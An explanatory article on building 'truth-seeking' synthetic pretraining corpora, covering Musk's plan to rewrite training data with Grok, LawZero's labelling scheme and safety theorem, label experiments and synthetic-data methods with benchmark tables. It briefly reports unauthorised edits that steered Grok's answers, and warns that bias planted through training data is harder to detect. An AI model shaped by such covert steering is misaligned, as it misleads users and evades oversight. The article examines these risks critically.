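# Training AI on a corpus generated for truth: how it would be built and checked, and what goes wrong when models learn from models

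## What is a truth-seeking training corpus, and who wants to build one?

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, gets most of its knowledge from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it is given an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and learns to predict what comes next from the words so far. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Recent models have trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens.

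For most of the short history of language models, people wrote nearly all of the training text, and developers collected it from the web. In a truth-seeking corpus, an AI model would write or correct the text, with accuracy as the stated aim, and later models would learn from the result. Text that a model produces for training is called synthetic data. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the student. The two can be successive versions of one system, as in the best-known proposal, Elon Musk's.

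### What is wrong with web text

The earliest models of this type learned from small, fairly tidy collections such as books and Wikipedia. Then researchers found that more text reliably gave better models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how datasets grew until they covered most of the web that a program can crawl. Nobody can fact-check that much writing by hand. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that a random document from a leading lab's pretraining set is "total garbage", full of stock tickers and slop, and that the average example contains "factual mistakes, errors, nonsensical things". He was surprised that training on it works at all, and guessed that at a large enough scale the noise washes out and some signal remains.

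The errors get into the model because it is trained to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle, the model does better at its task by predicting the wrong year on that page. If a thousand other pages give the right year, the model will usually learn the right one, which is presumably what Karpathy means by errors washing out. That won't help when the mistake is more common than the correct version, when a fact appears on only one or two pages, or when a claim has become false since most of the pages about it appeared.

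Even well-kept text has this problem. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a program called CLAIRE, which takes one fact from Wikipedia and uses a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. Of 700 facts drawn at random from the English edition, CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23 as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. In one of their examples, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth. More than half of the contradictions in a larger set they collected were numbers that didn't match, many off by exactly one. The causes they name are outdated information, editors who don't know what other articles contain, and slips.

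The 3.3% figure is a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. It also excludes errors that appear only once in Wikipedia or are repeated consistently. Wikipedia is also among the most carefully maintained text on the web.

### What Musk announced

The most prominent plan to clean this up began with a political dispute. In June 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about political violence. Grok replied that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, by CNN's Hadas Gold, reported that Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", although Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days Musk promised a new version of Grok.

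The text of his post survives in LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Launch Soon With Advanced Reasoning, Ability to Provide Missing Information* (2025). xAI would use Grok 3.5, which might end up with the name Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes along the way. The company would then retrain the model on the result. Musk gave his reason in one line: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the sort described above.)

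He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for the training, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, according to Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025). The request fits poorly with the rest of the plan, because choosing which truths deserve more space is a different task from deleting errors. A corpus could pass every fact-check and still lean heavily one way because of what its makers included and left out.

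Musk described the procedure in more detail that September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. In his account, reported in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025), Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page and identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then rewrites the source to remove the false statements, correct the half-true ones and add the missing context. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which is the main public example of this approach. Musk was still promoting Grok as truthful in July 2026, when the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 and he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its rivals (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

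Five months before the June post, Musk made one of the better arguments against its plan. He said in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that AI training had already used up the sum of human knowledge and would have to rely on synthetic data, which makes hallucinations (plausible but false statements from a model) more likely. He compared the process to a model writing an essay and then grading it. The plan to have Grok judge and rewrite the world's text, then train on its own corrections, looks a lot like that. Musk did not mention an outside grader in the June post or in his September account of the procedure.

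LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prefers labelling statements in the training text to silently rewriting them.

### The first objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called Musk's plan to rewrite the training data "straight out of 1984" in his newsletter. He argues that language models from different companies give rather similar, middle-of-the-road answers on politics because they have all trained on more or less the same internet text. Adjusting a finished model can make its answers more distinctive, but probably also less accurate. An owner with strong opinions who wants a model with a really different outlook therefore has to change its training data. On this view, Musk turned to the data because he had tried the easier methods and Grok still disagreed with him.

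xAI's record made the suspicion easy to hold. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* lists several earlier interventions. In February 2025 an xAI employee altered Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation; xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised modification. Against this, a source told Gold that Musk's advisers had warned him Grok "can't just be molded" to his own point of view, and that he understood.

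Much of this criticism is about Musk and wouldn't apply to a developer with no political stake in the answers. But any developer would still need a person or a model to decide what counts as an error, and those decisions are very hard to see once a student model has trained on the corrected text. A trained model has no edit history that anyone can open, as a Wikipedia article does. Researchers made a similar point to Axios, which reported that preferences introduced through methods such as the choice of training data could be more pervasive and harder to detect than the clumsy interventions already made to Grok. The exchange that started the affair had already raised this problem. Government data supported Grok's answer, Musk said the answer was false, and a corpus built for truth would have to include one position or the other as correct.

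Other objections were practical. Marcus doubted that xAI could automate the rewriting to Musk's satisfaction, because the internet is so large, and expected that a model fed deliberately altered text might do worse on unrelated tests. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining would make Grok "almost certainly worse", since it would mean removing a lot of data and adding a bias. Neither man offered measurements to support his predictions. The predictions are also less obvious than they sound, since developers already improve their models by filtering and rewriting training text on a huge scale.

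### The case for trying

Support for the idea doesn't have to depend on Musk's politics. Karpathy argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there are huge gains to be had because the internet is so bad, and that "we need intelligent models to help us refine even the pre-training set". He thinks present models have to be very large partly because they use so much of their capacity to memorise junk. But he would like to strip out most of the facts and keep the reasoning, so that a small model could look facts up when it needs them, whereas Musk wants the facts to stay in and be right. Karpathy also warned that text from models is "silently collapsed", meaning that each sample looks fine, but ten samples are nearly the same. He said a model that trains on too much of its own output deteriorates, which researchers call model collapse.

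The argument for accuracy in particular is that a capable model can compare far more sources than the author of a web page, who usually knows only a few. It can check a hundred accounts of an event against each other and find that two of them can't both be right, or that ninety copy the same mistaken one. With CLAIRE, a small working example, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour than with their preferred search engines and chatbots.

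It did much worse without the editors. Nearly half of its flags in the random sample turned out to be wrong when people checked them. On a harder test set, the best fully automatic system that Semnani and colleagues tried ranked a contradicted fact as more suspect than a sound one 75.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. That system used models from 2025, and today's much stronger models would probably score higher. But however strong the model, comparing two accounts of a dukedom can show only that they disagree about a date. Someone still has to check the original sources to learn which account is right.

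### More text, better-presented text, truer text

Developers mostly make synthetic text for reasons other than Musk's, so reports of labs training on trillions of synthetic tokens don't mean that something like his plan is already well under way.

One reason to generate training text is that human-written text is limited. The research group Epoch AI has projected that developers will run out of public human-written text by about 2032, as Fortune noted, and the good text runs short first. A common remedy is rephrasing, in which a generator rewrites an existing document in another form while keeping its content. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia applied five rewriting prompts to decent but not outstanding pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. The stated purpose was to increase the supply of unique high-quality tokens. The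 *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model was being trained on the most valuable parts of the corpus too many times, and that rephrasing gave the developers more usable material.

Presentation is another reason. Niklaus and colleagues had generators turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical word problems, then trained small student models on an even mix of the rewritten text and ordinary web text. They judged each method by the student's average score on 12 benchmarks. Word problems did best of the new formats, scoring 15.31 against 13.77 for the strongest ordinary web dataset. The generator behind that result had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it did slightly better than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. A model that small is a poor fact-checker, so if it serves as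 well as a much larger one, the benefit can't owe much to the generator catching mistakes.

Making text truer is a separate aim, and the other two can work against it. A faithful rephrasing of a false page is still false, even if it reads better, and rephrasing the page with five different prompts may show the student model the same falsehood five more times. Some developers openly say they are not aiming for truth. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, most of the synthetic data used to train them is unverified. The developers did not check the mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code, and they deliberately kept worked solutions that contain mistakes because variety mattered more to them than correctness.

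Synthetic training data now runs to trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, for models that trained on between 15 and 22 trillion in total. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which trained on 17 trillion tokens, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of small models trained only on synthetic data.

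So part of Marcus's practical objection is out of date. A mid-sized company can now hire a supplier to rewrite a large fraction of the web by machine. But these projects have not shown that anyone can do this and get the facts right. It remains to be seen whether such a corpus can be made true, and what happens to the models that train on it.

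## Should false statements be corrected, deleted or labelled?

Anyone who sets out to remove the errors from a corpus has to decide what counts as one. This is harder than it sounds, because the truth of a sentence can depend on a date, a definition, somebody's taste or the plot of a film. Take a short paragraph of the kind an encyclopedia might carry:

> Mount Everest is 8,848.86 metres high, or about 29,032 feet. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1953. George Mallory and Andrew Irvine had died on the mountain in 1924 without reaching the top. Kami Rita Sherpa holds the record for the most ascents. Crowds have spoiled the climb. In the film *2012*, a flood carries a giant ship towards the north face.

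The claims in it differ in what it would take to settle them.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,848.86 metres is about 29,032 feet | Proved or computed | Arithmetic |
| The mountain is 8,848.86 metres high | Measured | A survey, once people agree on what to measure |
| Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit on 29 May 1953 | Documented | Records and witnesses from the time |
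| Mallory and Irvine never reached the top | Contested among experts | Nothing found so far |
| Kami Rita Sherpa holds the record | True at a date | An up-to-date list of ascents |
| Crowds have spoiled the climb | A matter of value | No measurement |
| A flood carries a ship towards the north face | Fiction | Watching the film |

The conversion of Everest's height from metres to feet is fixed, but the height itself depends on how it is measured. In 2005 China's surveyors announced a figure of 8,844.43 metres, about four metres less than the one Nepal used, mainly because they measured to the rock and Nepal included the snow on top. The two countries announced the present figure together in 2020. A program that compares documents would flag the older figures as a contradiction, and if it were built to fix contradictions, it would replace a sound measurement.

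A checker could easily miss the problem with the claim about Mallory and Irvine. It combines the accepted fact that the two men died on the mountain with the claim that they failed to reach the summit, which historians of mountaineering still dispute. Kami Rita Sherpa has broken his own record many times, so a page that gives the number of his ascents may be right for only a year. The remark about crowds is worded like a fact, but two people who agreed on how many climbers there were last May could still disagree about whether they spoiled anything. The statement about the ship is true of the film but false of the world, and a rule that deleted every false statement about the world would delete most novels.

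A text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "Edmund Hillary reached the summit of Everest on 29 May 1953" is accurate, but a reader who knows nothing else may well conclude that he climbed alone. A guide for would-be climbers could describe the route and the cost correctly and never mention that more than 300 people have died on the mountain. Emphasis can also mislead, because a language model learns from how often things appear together. If nine in ten documents about Everest are about deaths, the model will tend to bring up death whenever someone asks about the mountain, even if each document is accurate. Checking each claim would not reveal the problem, as with Musk's "divisive facts".

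### Three ways to treat an error

Suppose the corpus contains a 2005 news report that gives the Chinese figure for Everest's height, 8,844.43 metres, and a human or machine editor changes it to the current figure, 8,848.86. That gives the student one more example of the current height, which helps if a user asks for it. But the report accurately recorded what Chinese surveyors announced in 2005, and it now gives a number they didn't announce until 2020. Correcting historical text often causes this problem. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who held that the Sun revolves around the Earth. If an editor corrected his astronomy, the corpus would misreport what he wrote.

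Correction also removes disagreement from the corpus. If a hundred pages disagree about Mallory and an editor makes them all agree, the student can't learn from them that anyone ever disagreed. It would probably answer a question about Mallory as confidently as a question about feet and metres. If the editor chose wrongly, all hundred pages now contain the mistake, whereas some of them were right before the edit.

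Deletion is safer than correction in one respect, because nobody invents anything. But deleting the 2005 report also removes whatever else was in it, and the student loses a chance to learn that people have measured the mountain in different ways. Musk's procedure for Grok removes false statements and rewrites half-true ones, so it has the problems of both deletion and correction.

Some evidence suggests that removing all bad text from the training data can leave a model worse off. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text developed a more distinct internal representation of toxic language, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards by adjusting the model's internal activity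 as it generates text. When both were adjusted this way, a model with about a tenth of its training text from 4chan produced less toxic output than one trained only on clean text. Without the adjustment, the 4chan text made the models more toxic.

Abuse is different from factual error, and the models were small, so the result is only suggestive for a corpus generated for truth. But the same reasoning seems to apply to falsehoods. People will ask any widely used chatbot about miracle cures and claims that the Moon landings were faked, and a student model that has never seen these claims is poorly prepared to explain what is wrong with them.

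Labelling would keep the Chinese figure unchanged and record who gave it: "China's surveyors announced in 2005 that Everest is 8,844.43 metres high." That sentence is true whatever the mountain's height. Labelling also preserves the disagreement, so a careful reader could discover that the two countries were measuring different things.

Labelling is the most laborious of the three policies. Many web pages have no named author. A newspaper may report that a minister said that a study had found something, which takes three labels, and software could get any of them wrong. The labels also make the corpus longer. A bigger problem is that the student model might not use them at all. The most developed proposal for a labelled corpus addresses this by changing the student's training method as well as its training data.

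### How LawZero would label a corpus

The proposal comes from LawZero, whose planned system is called Scientist AI. In his November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called the data-processing part "truthification", because it turns statements that may be false into statements that are certainly true. LawZero now calls it contextualization. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version.

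The process begins with much the same raw text that other developers use. Software sorts every record into one of two kinds and writes each kind in its own fixed syntax, so that a neural network can easily tell them apart. Factual syntax is used for directly measured values, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date attached. In doubtful cases, the software uses the communication act. Bengio said in his talk that even claims in scientific papers belong in this category. A greeting such as "Hello!" also goes there, because it is neither true nor false, but it is true that somebody said it.

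Only the conversion to feet and perhaps the surveyors' own readings in the Everest paragraph would qualify for factual syntax. The corpus would record the other claims as statements that a certain encyclopedia made in a certain year. The remark about crowds causes no special difficulty, as Bengio and colleagues emphasize, because people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all can still agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong".

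Next comes training. An ordinary student learns to give probabilities for the next token. LawZero's model, which it calls the Predictor, learns to take a whole statement and give the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets the output 0.05. Bengio and colleagues write the target as

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>),

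where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, D<sub>n</sub> is the corpus of n labelled records, and P<sub>0</sub> stands for the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. In words, the Predictor should give the probability that an ideal reasoner would give after taking account of every record. Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior. No computer can calculate it exactly for a corpus of this size, so training can only approach it.

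Labels alone would not teach the Predictor to judge whether a claim is true. A model could learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth without learning to estimate whether it does. LawZero therefore adds a rule that whenever a record reports someone's claim, the possible explanations for the record must include whether the claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, which might include the speaker's loyalties or intentions. The Predictor must assign probabilities to all of them, and training favours the combination that best accounts for the whole corpus. After training, a user can ask about the Sun in factual syntax and get the Predictor's probability, whereas an ordinary model would produce something a person might write.

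Simple arithmetic shows how the source information could matter. Suppose people of a certain kind make a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One such person making the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Five people who arrived at it independently multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, so a claim that started at even odds ends up more than 99% likely. If four of them copied the fifth, the factor is only 3 and the probability is 75%. If the speakers would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

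LawZero hopes to deal with popular falsehoods by labelling them. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of pages stating that the Earth is flat. They expect an ordinary model to start repeating the claim, while LawZero's Predictor would mostly learn more about the people who write such pages. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026, objected that today's models see plenty of conspiracy theories and mostly reject them. Bengio agreed, and said the stronger case was biases that most people share, which current models do learn. That seems right. Models mostly don't adopt a minority's errors in ordinary pretraining, so the test for labels is whether they help with errors that the majority makes. For those, the Predictor needs other evidence in the corpus that contradicts the error.

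### What LawZero has proved, and what it has built

The main theorem in the 2026 paper is about safety. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that blocks risky answers, would raise the chance of some specified harm above a set limit. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

They group randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and define R<sub>shell</sub> as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines if we assume that C<sub>bad</sub> is finite. They argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards them. But they can't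 compute either number directly in practice. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the Predictor will give the correct height of Everest.

The paper's separate argument for accuracy relies more heavily on assumptions. If the Predictor gets ever closer to the ideal probabilities as training continues, cases where it is confident and the ideal reasoner would not be become vanishingly rare. But the ideal reasoner can also be wrong, since it knows only what is in the corpus. The argument depends on the corpus being informative and on nobody having selected its contents to steer the result, so labelling does not solve the problem of omission. It also requires that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world, and that statements in factual syntax will keep their ordinary meaning in fields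 where the corpus contains hardly any such statements. The paper presents these last two assumptions as premises that still need testing.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the corpus would contain few verified facts on the subjects people care about most. In history or politics, there are usually only communication acts. The verified facts would come largely from mathematics, computer programs and science. They would mainly be used to teach the Predictor what a factual statement looks like, so that users can later ask questions about politics in the same form. Wiblin wondered whether what the Predictor learned from theorems would carry over to psychology. Bengio expects that if it didn't, the Predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which amounts to admitting ignorance. That failure would be fairly harmless. It would be worse if a statement in factual syntax came to mean something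 slightly different in politics than in arithmetic, and the Predictor confidently answered the wrong question. When someone at his 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

LawZero's examples leave some doubt about where the line between factual records and communication acts falls. The paper defines a factual record as a measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. Yet it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax, and LawZero's plain-language account adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but scientists concluded them from many measurements, and elsewhere the paper counts communicated scientific theories as communication acts. An editor would still have to decide which conclusions are certain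 enough to go in as facts. That is far less work than rewriting everything, since most of the text would stay as it was written. Bengio told Wiblin he was "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts would make little difference, but he cited no measurement.

LawZero also has not published a working version of the labelling process. The 2026 paper lists requirements for it but provides no finished algorithm. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and planned two sorts of experiment. One is to train small models, of under ten billion parameters, from scratch on labelled data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The other is to continue training a larger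 existing model with the new data and objective, which is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee. Early work has found that the benchmark scores of most openly available models fall after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to show that labelling does not reduce a model's ability.

Critics doubt that the plan can work even in principle. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that researchers have tried for decades to construct a formal language that maps onto reality, and that doing so may be impossible. It also argues that passive reading alone cannot reveal what causes what, because a correlation always fits several causal explanations and a system has to act on the world to tell them apart.

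The objection about language seems to me to apply more to schemes of formal logic than to LawZero's, which uses ordinary English, though the worry about drifting meanings is similar. The point about causes is statistically sound but less damaging than it looks. A reader who replied to the post noted that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe something as a cause. Human writing also contains the results of many experiments. The critics Wiblin summarises have a more practical complaint. They say leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

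### Do models make use of labels?

Researchers have tested simpler labels on ordinary language models, with fairly encouraging results. The easiest label to add is a web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a method called MeCo, which puts each document's address in front of its text during pretraining, then leaves the addresses out for the last part so that the finished model can work without them. With MeCo, a model reached the same level of performance with up to 33% less training data. Putting a suitable address in front of a question to the finished model improved its answers further and reduced harmful output.

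So a student model learns something about what to expect from different sources, with almost no extra work. The researchers ran each experiment only once, though they give reasons to expect little variation between runs, and they don't know why the method works. Faster learning also doesn't show that the model discounts claims from unreliable sites, because it may only have learned that sites differ in style and subject.

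Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of data quality more directly in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on synthetic biographies to measure exactly how much each model had memorised, then added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of about 20. Putting one special token in front of every useful document limited the drop to a factor of about two. With 300 appearances of each fact, the labelled mixture did as well as junk-free text had done with 100.

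The models learned that the text after the token was worth remembering, even though the token's meaning was never explained in training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. For a corpus built for truth, this is an argument against hurrying to delete, because marking the good text reversed most of the loss caused by the junk. But the junk in this experiment was random biographies that didn't contradict the good text, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to choose between two conflicting accounts of the same event.

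*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with conflicting information. The researchers gave well-known people meaningless aliases and trained models on definitions that said which alias belonged to whom, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition was tagged with one of two random strings, and only the definitions with one of these tags agreed with the answers. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags but no questions or answers. When asked about the new aliases, the models relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The effect appeared both in pretrained models and in models trained from scratch, and it tended to be stronger in larger ones.

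This is good evidence that a label can change how much a model learns from a statement, even if the label is gibberish. But the models could learn which tag was reliable only because the first round included answers to check the definitions against. LawZero's verified facts would have to provide such answers for a whole corpus, and there may be few of them for sources on politics or history.

Writing "the following is false" above a passage may work less well. In ordinary pretraining the student still learns to predict every word of the passage despite the warning, and it may remember the passage better than the warning. LawZero cites a related finding by Anthropic that training on text that merely mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. *Layer of Truth*, a study of models that continue pretraining on new material, found that their factual beliefs flipped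 after very little exposure to false text. A developer who keeps falsehoods in the corpus would be wise to put the label inside the sentence, as LawZero does with "Ptolemy wrote that", so that the student never has to predict the false claim as a plain statement of fact.

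## How is synthetic training text made, and how many errors does making it add?

To produce synthetic text, a developer gives a generator instructions and usually something to work from. The main methods differ in how much source text the generator has in front of it. This matters for accuracy, because whatever the source doesn't supply has to come from the generator's memory. An invented page from a travel company's website will show what each method does to facts:

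> Home > Treks > Nepal. Everest was first climbed on 29 May 1953 by Edmund Hilary and Tenzing Norgay. They set off from there last camp at 6.30 am, got to the top at 11.30 and stayed about 15 mins. Hillary was from Australia. CLICK HERE for prices!!!

The date and the times are right, but Hillary was a New Zealander.

### Rephrasing a page

Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced rephrasing as a pretraining method in 2024, under the name WRAP. The generator follows a set style, such as Wikipedia's, and the student trains on the rewritten pages together with ordinary ones. The travel page might come out like this:

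> On 29 May 1953, the Australian mountaineer Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay became the first people to climb Mount Everest. They left their highest camp at 6:30 a.m., reached the summit five hours later and remained there for about fifteen minutes.

This is very good rephrasing. The generator has corrected the spelling, dropped the advertisement and kept every claim, including the one about Australia. But the result is worse than the original in one way, because it has lost the bad spelling and exclamation marks, which hinted that nobody had checked the page. A student could learn from such hints to rely less on pages like this. The new version looks like an encyclopedia but is no more reliable than the original.

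Nvidia used rephrasing on a much larger scale for its Nemotron-CC dataset, which contains about two trillion rephrased tokens. Niklaus and colleagues reprint its five prompts, which produce questions and answers, textbook-like passages, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases and lists of facts. The prompt for textbook-like passages includes the line "Do not add or alter details," so a generator that obeys it has to keep the error that places Hillary in Australia. The prompt for questions requires "the correct answers" but doesn't specify what to do when the page is wrong, so one generator might copy the page and another might answer from memory.

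DatologyAI's BeyondWeb adds summaries and a prompt that tells the generator to continue a text in the same style. This is hardly rephrasing, because a generator continuing the travel page might describe Tenzing's later life or the price of a trek with no source for either.

Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase, a dataset made up of the word problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions from the first section. The travel page could become a problem about two climbers who leave camp at 6:30, arrive at 11:30 and rest for 15 minutes, where the reader works out how long after setting out they start down (5 hours and 15 minutes). The problem would leave out Hillary's nationality and nearly everything else about Everest.

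Real output is rougher than these invented examples. The FinePhrase samples include four versions of a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. In the tutorial version, he becomes the first black fellow of the American Institute of Architects in 1957. In the question-list version, he joins the institute's "first Black Fellowship", apparently a garbling of the same fact. The tutorial also lists the comedian Ellen DeGeneres among his clients. She was 21 when Williams died, so the original page presumably named her as a later owner of one of his houses. Another sample, from a page about heart monitors, defines cardiac output as stroke volume "and cardiac output combined", when it is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate. The generator was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably have avoided these errors, but Niklaus and colleagues chose SmolLM2 because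 it made the best training data of all the generators they tried.

### Expanding a small seed

A developer who distrusts the web can start from a few documents that people have vetted and generate a great deal of text from each. The French company Pleias did this for its SYNTH dataset, which starts from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Pleias trained generators to turn the articles into questions, answers and worked reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues put the result at 80 billion tokens, an average of about 1.6 million per article. Wikipedia has Hillary's nationality right, so the mistake of calling him Australian never gets in. But with so much text generated from each article, any mistake in an article could appear in hundreds of documents.

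Zitong Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes a similar method, EntiGraph, in more detail. The generator first lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how different combinations of them are related. Yang started with 265 articles and stories totalling 1.3 million tokens, and the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, expanded them to 455 million. Continued pretraining on this text raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 39.5% to 56.2% on multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it answered without access to them. Plain rephrasing of the same documents helped much less.

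EntiGraph would generate new sentences from the travel page, and some could build on its mistake about Hillary's nationality. Given Hillary and Everest as a pair, a generator might write about how far the Himalayas are from the climber's native Australia, which would be reasonable if the page were right.

### Writing textbooks from a topic

Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style data popular in 2023, and Hugging Face later released a similar open dataset, Cosmopedia. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers sampled keywords from web pages to get a wide range of topics. A seven-billion-parameter model then wrote short textbooks on those topics for various audiences, in chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises. The researchers stressed accuracy in their instructions but gave the model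 almost no source material to draw on.

The generated text might keep only the words "Everest" and "1953" from the travel page. The generator would probably get Hillary's nationality right, because he appears often in its training data. But a whole chapter needs more detail, perhaps including the name of the climber who helped carry supplies to the last camp. If the generator hasn't memorized that name, it can easily produce a plausible but wrong one.

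Microsoft's phi-4, released in 2024, is an older example of this weakness. Its developers argued that textbook-style data is particularly good for reasoning but, as Kang and colleagues note, acknowledged that it can limit a model's factual grounding and make it more likely to hallucinate.

### Learning how documents are related

All these methods rely on a generator that already follows instructions, often one much stronger than the student. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could get more out of a fixed corpus without such a generator. Their method has three steps.

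1. Software turns every document into a list of 1,024 numbers, chosen so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. It pairs up documents whose lists are close and throws out pairs that are near copies.
2. A model that has already pretrained on the corpus continues its training on these pairs. It learns to predict the second document from the first.
3. The same model then receives documents from the corpus and writes a new companion for each.

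Nobody tells the model what to keep, so from the travel page it might write a forum thread in which a hiker asks how long the last day's climb takes. Yang and colleagues think the model identifies a document's subject and writes something new about it, which would explain why the results are so varied.

It also explains why they aren't reliable. In one example, the original forum post calls Caffe Calabria by far the best coffeehouse in San Diego and complains that Café Lestat has good beans but average baristas. In one of the synthetic companions, Café Lestat is the stand-out and its baristas are amazing. The companion also says that San Diego has just under 100 coffee shops, nearly half on one avenue, but those figures aren't in the portion of the post that Yang and colleagues print.

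### Which text gives the best scores?

Niklaus and colleagues compared most of these methods under the same conditions, using students with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 21 billion tokens. For the rephrasing prompts, the ordinary half of the mixture was FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages. The table gives each student's average score over the 12 benchmarks and its score on one of them, TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

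| Training text | Kind | Average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-LQ (poor pages) | Web | 8.83 | 10.83 |
| SYNTH | Expanded seed | 10.03 | 6.07 |
| Cosmopedia | Textbook style | 10.33 | 2.34 |
| Nemotron-CC, textbook-like passages | Rephrased | 11.81 | 10.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ (educational pages) | Web | 11.82 | 11.62 |
| BeyondWeb, summaries | Rephrased | 13.01 | 10.83 |
| Nemotron-CC, Wikipedia style | Rephrased | 13.14 | 11.77 |
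| BeyondWeb, continuations | Continued | 13.73 | 12.03 |
| DCLM (filtered pages) | Web | 13.77 | 13.76 |
| Tutorials | Rephrased | 14.30 | 14.42 |
| Lists of questions | Rephrased | 14.45 | 13.46 |
| Nemotron-CC, questions and answers | Rephrased | 14.58 | 12.03 |
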